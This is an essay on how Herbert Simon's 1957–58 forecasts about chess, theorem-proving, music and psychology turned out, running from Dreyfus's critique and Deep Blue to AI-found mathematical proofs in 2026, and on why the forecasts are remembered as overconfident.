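Dreyfus was right about the pace of progress. By 1985 machines still could not do all the work a man can do, and translation and ordinary conversation stayed difficult for much longer than the optimists of the 1950s had expected.

Dreyfus was also largely right about the limits of hand-written rules. Researchers never managed to write down enough facts and rules for a computer to use language as people do. Machines became good at it after researchers trained them on enormous amounts of text. He had seen part of this in 1965, when he wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a language was to program it to learn about the world. But he did not think this would solve the problem, because he believed that learning a language already required the abilities that programs lacked.

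His claim about hardware proved wrong. He predicted that significant progress on everyday language, and on complex problems such as chess, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Today's systems, which can translate, draft policies and beat any person at chess, still run on digital computers. Papert had asked his readers to imagine computers with a thousand or a million times more capacity, and today's computers have far exceeded that.

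Dreyfus accepted one way round his objection in principle. The brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He said this would not show that the brain itself works in discrete steps. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating anything, even though a computer can calculate the result step by step. This is a sound point against the same-process premise. But he dismissed simulation as a practical route to intelligent machines, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving even the simplest would take too long.

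Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a digital computer could run a neural network, which learns by adjusting many numerical connections. Such a network needs neither hand-written rules nor a full simulation of the brain and its chemistry. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took Shannon to mean that such a machine could not be digital. Programmers later got much of this behaviour from software on ordinary digital chips.

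In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of artificial intelligence, one that used logic and symbols and one that used statistics and was inspired by the brain. Hubert's 1965 criticisms are much stronger against the first school than against digital computers in general. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he presented his book as "a view of a bygone period of history".

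The success of the second school also weakens Simon's argument. Modern systems search, and they draw on a vast store of information, as he expected in 1973. But they learned most of that information from examples, and it is not stored mainly as rules that a programmer wrote. That was a much bigger change than the "moderate extrapolation" of 1958. This change does not refute the range forecast, which was about the problems machines would handle, not their method.

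## How the forecasts came out and why the claim is remembered as overconfident

### Chess, thirty years late

When Simon's ten years ran out in November 1967, the world chess champion was Tigran Petrosian, a Soviet grandmaster. Greenblatt's program at MIT played creditable tournament chess, but far below Petrosian's level. Simon had made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing, but the forecast was still wrong, because no computer of 1967 would have won the title even if allowed to enter.

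In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, by 3½ points to 2½. In a mailing-list post that October, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) noted that no major chess organisation recognised the match as a world title match. He still thought the forecast had arguably come true, since most people regarded Kasparov as the best human player. That seems right, because Simon's exception about the rules suggests that he was predicting how well a computer would play, not whether officials would give it a title.

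People who followed the match disagreed about why the machine won. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997) has two parts, one by the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other by Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. Seirawan attributed the result to the machine's "brute calculating ability" of 200 million positions a second. Simon and Munakata thought chess knowledge had made the difference.

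Simon and Munakata concluded that knowledge accounted for most of Deep Blue's improvement after it lost its first match with Kasparov in 1996. IBM had doubled its speed, but even after discarding the moves it did not need to follow, Deep Blue had about four or five continuations to examine at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead would have required four or five times the speed, so doubling the speed gained it half a turn at most. Yet the grandmasters who watched, and Kasparov himself, noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Deep Blue's knowledge included a large store of openings and a way of scoring positions that could give the same feature different weights in different positions. A bishop, for example, might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

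This explains why Deep Blue improved between the matches better than it explains how the machine got close to Kasparov's level. Simon and Munakata themselves wrote that a human player almost certainly never searches more than 1,000 branches before a move, while Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. They also accepted that its designers had not meant it to imitate a person. So the match fulfilled the forecast, which was about the result, but gave little support to Simon's reason for it. In 1957 he had expected computers to succeed because researchers were learning how people solve problems.

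### What counts as discovering a theorem

For Simon's forecast about mathematics to come true, a computer had to "discover and prove" a new and important theorem. No program had done anything like this by November 1967.

Later cases came closer, but each was doubtful. Mathematicians used computers to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. They also used computers to show that the projective plane of order 10, a regular arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, cannot exist. In both proofs, people devised the argument and the computer worked through a huge number of cases. Sullivan thought the Robbins problem was a better match. It asks whether a short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra. Herbert Robbins posed it in the 1930s, and a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996.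 Sullivan's reservation was that the program had proved the theorem but not discovered it.

Requiring the computer to come up with the theorem itself may be too strict. In his address, Simon said that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs, although people had given it the theorems. If finding the proof is enough, the Robbins result fulfills the forecast as long as it was important enough, which the forecast's wording doesn't settle.

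Even in 2025, the results were mostly modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of the results with enough work.

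This changed within a few months in 2026. In September, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a fatal flaw. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Rumours about the proof's origin, which OpenAI denied, make it a slightly awkward test of whether a computer made the discovery.

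The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a clearer case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in the branch of logic that the Logic Theorist worked in. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "p or q or not-r". With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the hypothesis dates from 1999. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed number c above zero. If that were true, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to n.

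OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this shrinks towards zero as n increases, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. It has less practical value, and Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities.

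Anthropic reached the same conclusion independently. The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. People had posed the question, and the model answered it by finding an algorithm that could not exist if the hypothesis were true. This seems to meet any reasonable definition of "discover and prove".

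The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous but fits the wording less well. The hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

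The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. But Alpöge and Claude shared the discovery. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and said Claude made a crucial late suggestion. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

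So the forecast about mathematics came true in 2026, 59 years after its deadline, or 29 years after it if the Robbins proof counts.

### Music and psychology

Nobody can give a comparable date for music. Simon did not say how many critics had to approve, or whether they should know that a computer wrote the piece. One judge had liked the ILLIAC's music, but the forecast was about critics in general. In 1997 Sullivan could not name a partial match and asked the other members of the list for one. AI systems now write complete songs on request, and many people listen to them, but Simon predicted critics' approval rather than popularity. A listener who mistakes a computer's piece for a person's has not judged it to be good. The forecast had not clearly come true by 1967, and its wording is too loose to support a much firmer conclusion.

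Simon's forecast about psychology was wrong in 1967 and has not come true as worded since. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies still ran no simulations of thinking in 1969, even though its co-founder George Miller supported the new psychology. The centre used its computer to run experiments, but in 1965–66 debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the machine's 83 hours of use in an average week. Even at Carnegie, where Simon and his colleagues had money for computer simulation from about 1961, most of the younger psychologists they tried to recruit "did not become believers".

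Wider acceptance came after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon agreed with Gigerenzer and Goldstein that the computers were the reason. By then many psychologists thought of the mind as something that processes information, which was a large part of what Simon had hoped for. But he had predicted the form that most theories would take, and a psychologist can believe that thinking is computation without writing a program or describing one. Much of psychology also deals with personality, relationships and mental illness, where theories are mostly in ordinary prose.

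### How close machines have come to the human range

After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kit Yates wrote that people would look back on it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he compared it to "Move 37", a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished expert Go players in 2016.

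This is strong evidence of machines' ability, but weaker evidence that they can handle a wide range of problems. A proof is either valid or not, so mathematics is ill-structured only in the way that chess is. The vague, verbal problems that Simon began with are a harder test of the range forecast. Machines have made great progress on these too. An executive can now ask an AI system for a draft sick-leave policy and get one worth editing. It can also propose ways to evaluate a school system, though its proposals, like a human consultant's, are hard to judge.

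If "handle" means dealing with a problem passably, the range forecast has largely come true. As recently as 2020, Conversable Economist wrote that machines were still "a considerable distance" from it, and described most of what people called artificial intelligence as software that trains itself on data to make better predictions. That was a fair view at the time. Training on data has also produced much of the range.

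Whether the forecast came true is less clear if "handle" means doing the work as well as an expert would. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. Fortnow called the day of the release unforgettable in *Open No More* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, but noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. AI also hasn't settled P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In December the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised new readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

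These failures are weak evidence against the range forecast, because nobody else had solved the problems either. Simon compared the problems machines would handle with those to which people have applied their minds, and people have worked on P versus NP for decades without solving it.

A more relevant gap is in explanation. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, not only whether it is, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why". According to a label on the page for Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT, people understand only "some parts" of it. In its October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. AI systems may well help write the explanations,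 and Alpöge expects people to be able to simplify his proof substantially, but much of this work remained to be done in late 2026.

People also chose these problems. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described formulating a vague problem as one mark of creative thinking. The famous results of 2026 provide little evidence that machines can do this, because mathematicians had already made the questions precise, in some cases more than a century earlier.

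### How the passage became a stock example

Critics attacked the address before the deadline for its forecasts had passed. Bellman called its language irresponsible within months, and Dreyfus opened his 1965 review of the field by quoting the claim. Neither could yet say that the forecasts had failed, so they argued that Simon had claimed more than his evidence supported.

By the 1990s, people were using the forecasts as a standard historical example. Sullivan copied the wording from course notes by Alan Bundy, who taught artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Sullivan thought it useful and fun to look back at old predictions because members of his mailing list were making so many new ones. A year later, William Rapaport, who taught computer science and philosophy at Buffalo, wanted to cite the chess forecast in a paper on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for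 a person in conversation. He remembered the year and the deadline but had to ask Simon where the forecast had appeared. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon told him that the forecasts had nothing to do with the Turing test and suggested that he read the whole article.

A 2020 Conversable Economist post takes the address as evidence that the people with the most imagination and expertise in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties. The post adds that excessive optimism in 1957 does not prove that optimism today is unfounded. The website Boys Who Cried AI is less cautious and lists the chess forecast among failed predictions.

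The passage suits this use unusually well because it is short, its authors were eminent, and its chess forecast had a deadline that anyone could check. Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. The claim about thinking machines directly follows the list of forecasts, so readers can easily let the missed chess deadline count against the rest of the passage too.

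### Simon's defence

Simon did not regret the forecasts. In an email to Rapaport sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn.

Simon gave Rapaport no argument for this, but Hans Berliner remembered hearing one from him. Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki that he laughed when he learned of the chess forecast. He had read about Newell, Shaw and Simon's program and saw nothing in it close to even master-level play. Whenever he later raised the matter with Simon, Simon replied that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field" towards certain goals. Simon would also point to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings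 of human flight.

These two defences do not fit together well. A prediction must be accurate to be successful futurology, but it can galvanise a field and still be wrong. Leonardo's drawings also had no deadline, whereas Simon set one of ten years. If he had wanted only to set a goal, he could have said that a computer would one day be champion.

There is some evidence that Simon's enthusiasm for chess had an effect. He hired George Baylor, a student who had beaten him at the game, to work on chess programs, and in 1967 he encouraged Berliner to visit Carnegie Mellon. The university became a centre of computer chess, and two people who worked on it there, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, later helped build Deep Blue. But this does not show that the forecast itself was responsible. Berliner wrote that Greenblatt's program had encouraged him to try writing his own, and Baylor remembered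 the forecast mainly as something Simon was "stuck with".

How well the defence works depends on which mistake the critics mean, but they are right about the timing. Chess took about 40 years instead of ten, and the theorem took 69. Berliner objected that the program had shown serious weaknesses and had never played a tournament game, and anyone who read about it in 1958 could have made the same objection then. Simon gave no range of dates and no estimate of how likely he was to be wrong, although he had warned his audience that successful programs were still very few.

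He was also partly wrong about method. Deep Blue used knowledge, as he stressed, but it relied on far more search than any person could manage, and the systems that solved the problems of 2026 learned mainly from data. But Simon was right about what was possible in chess and mathematics, where many people would have bet against him. If "highly successful" means that he picked out things computers would eventually do, he had a reasonable case by 1998, and the results of 2026 have made it stronger. The phrase is hard to defend if the dates count, and Simon had put "within ten years" in all four forecasts.

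### What one forecast can show about a field

The address is poor evidence of how researchers in general judged the future of AI. People repeat it because it was bold and wrong about the date, and they have less reason to repeat a cautious forecast that proved correct. A collection of only famous failures will make experts look overconfident, whatever experts as a whole believed.

Forecasts that underestimated computers are just as easy to collect. Seirawan expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue quite easily and was stunned when Kasparov lost. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were a long way from his dream of an AI system that could fill in the details of one of his proofs and verify it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits he had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves less than five years later, and says he has given up predicting what they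 will prove next. These examples are no more representative than Simon's. Someone who wanted to know how well a field forecasts would have to gather its predictions, including the dull ones, without regard to how they turned out.

Gelernter's 1960 remark that hardly any expert doubted machines would soon prove interesting theorems is somewhat better evidence of what researchers thought in Simon's time. He was describing his colleagues' views as well as his own, which suggests that Simon was not alone in his optimism. But it is still one man's impression of a small field, and he shared the optimism he was reporting.
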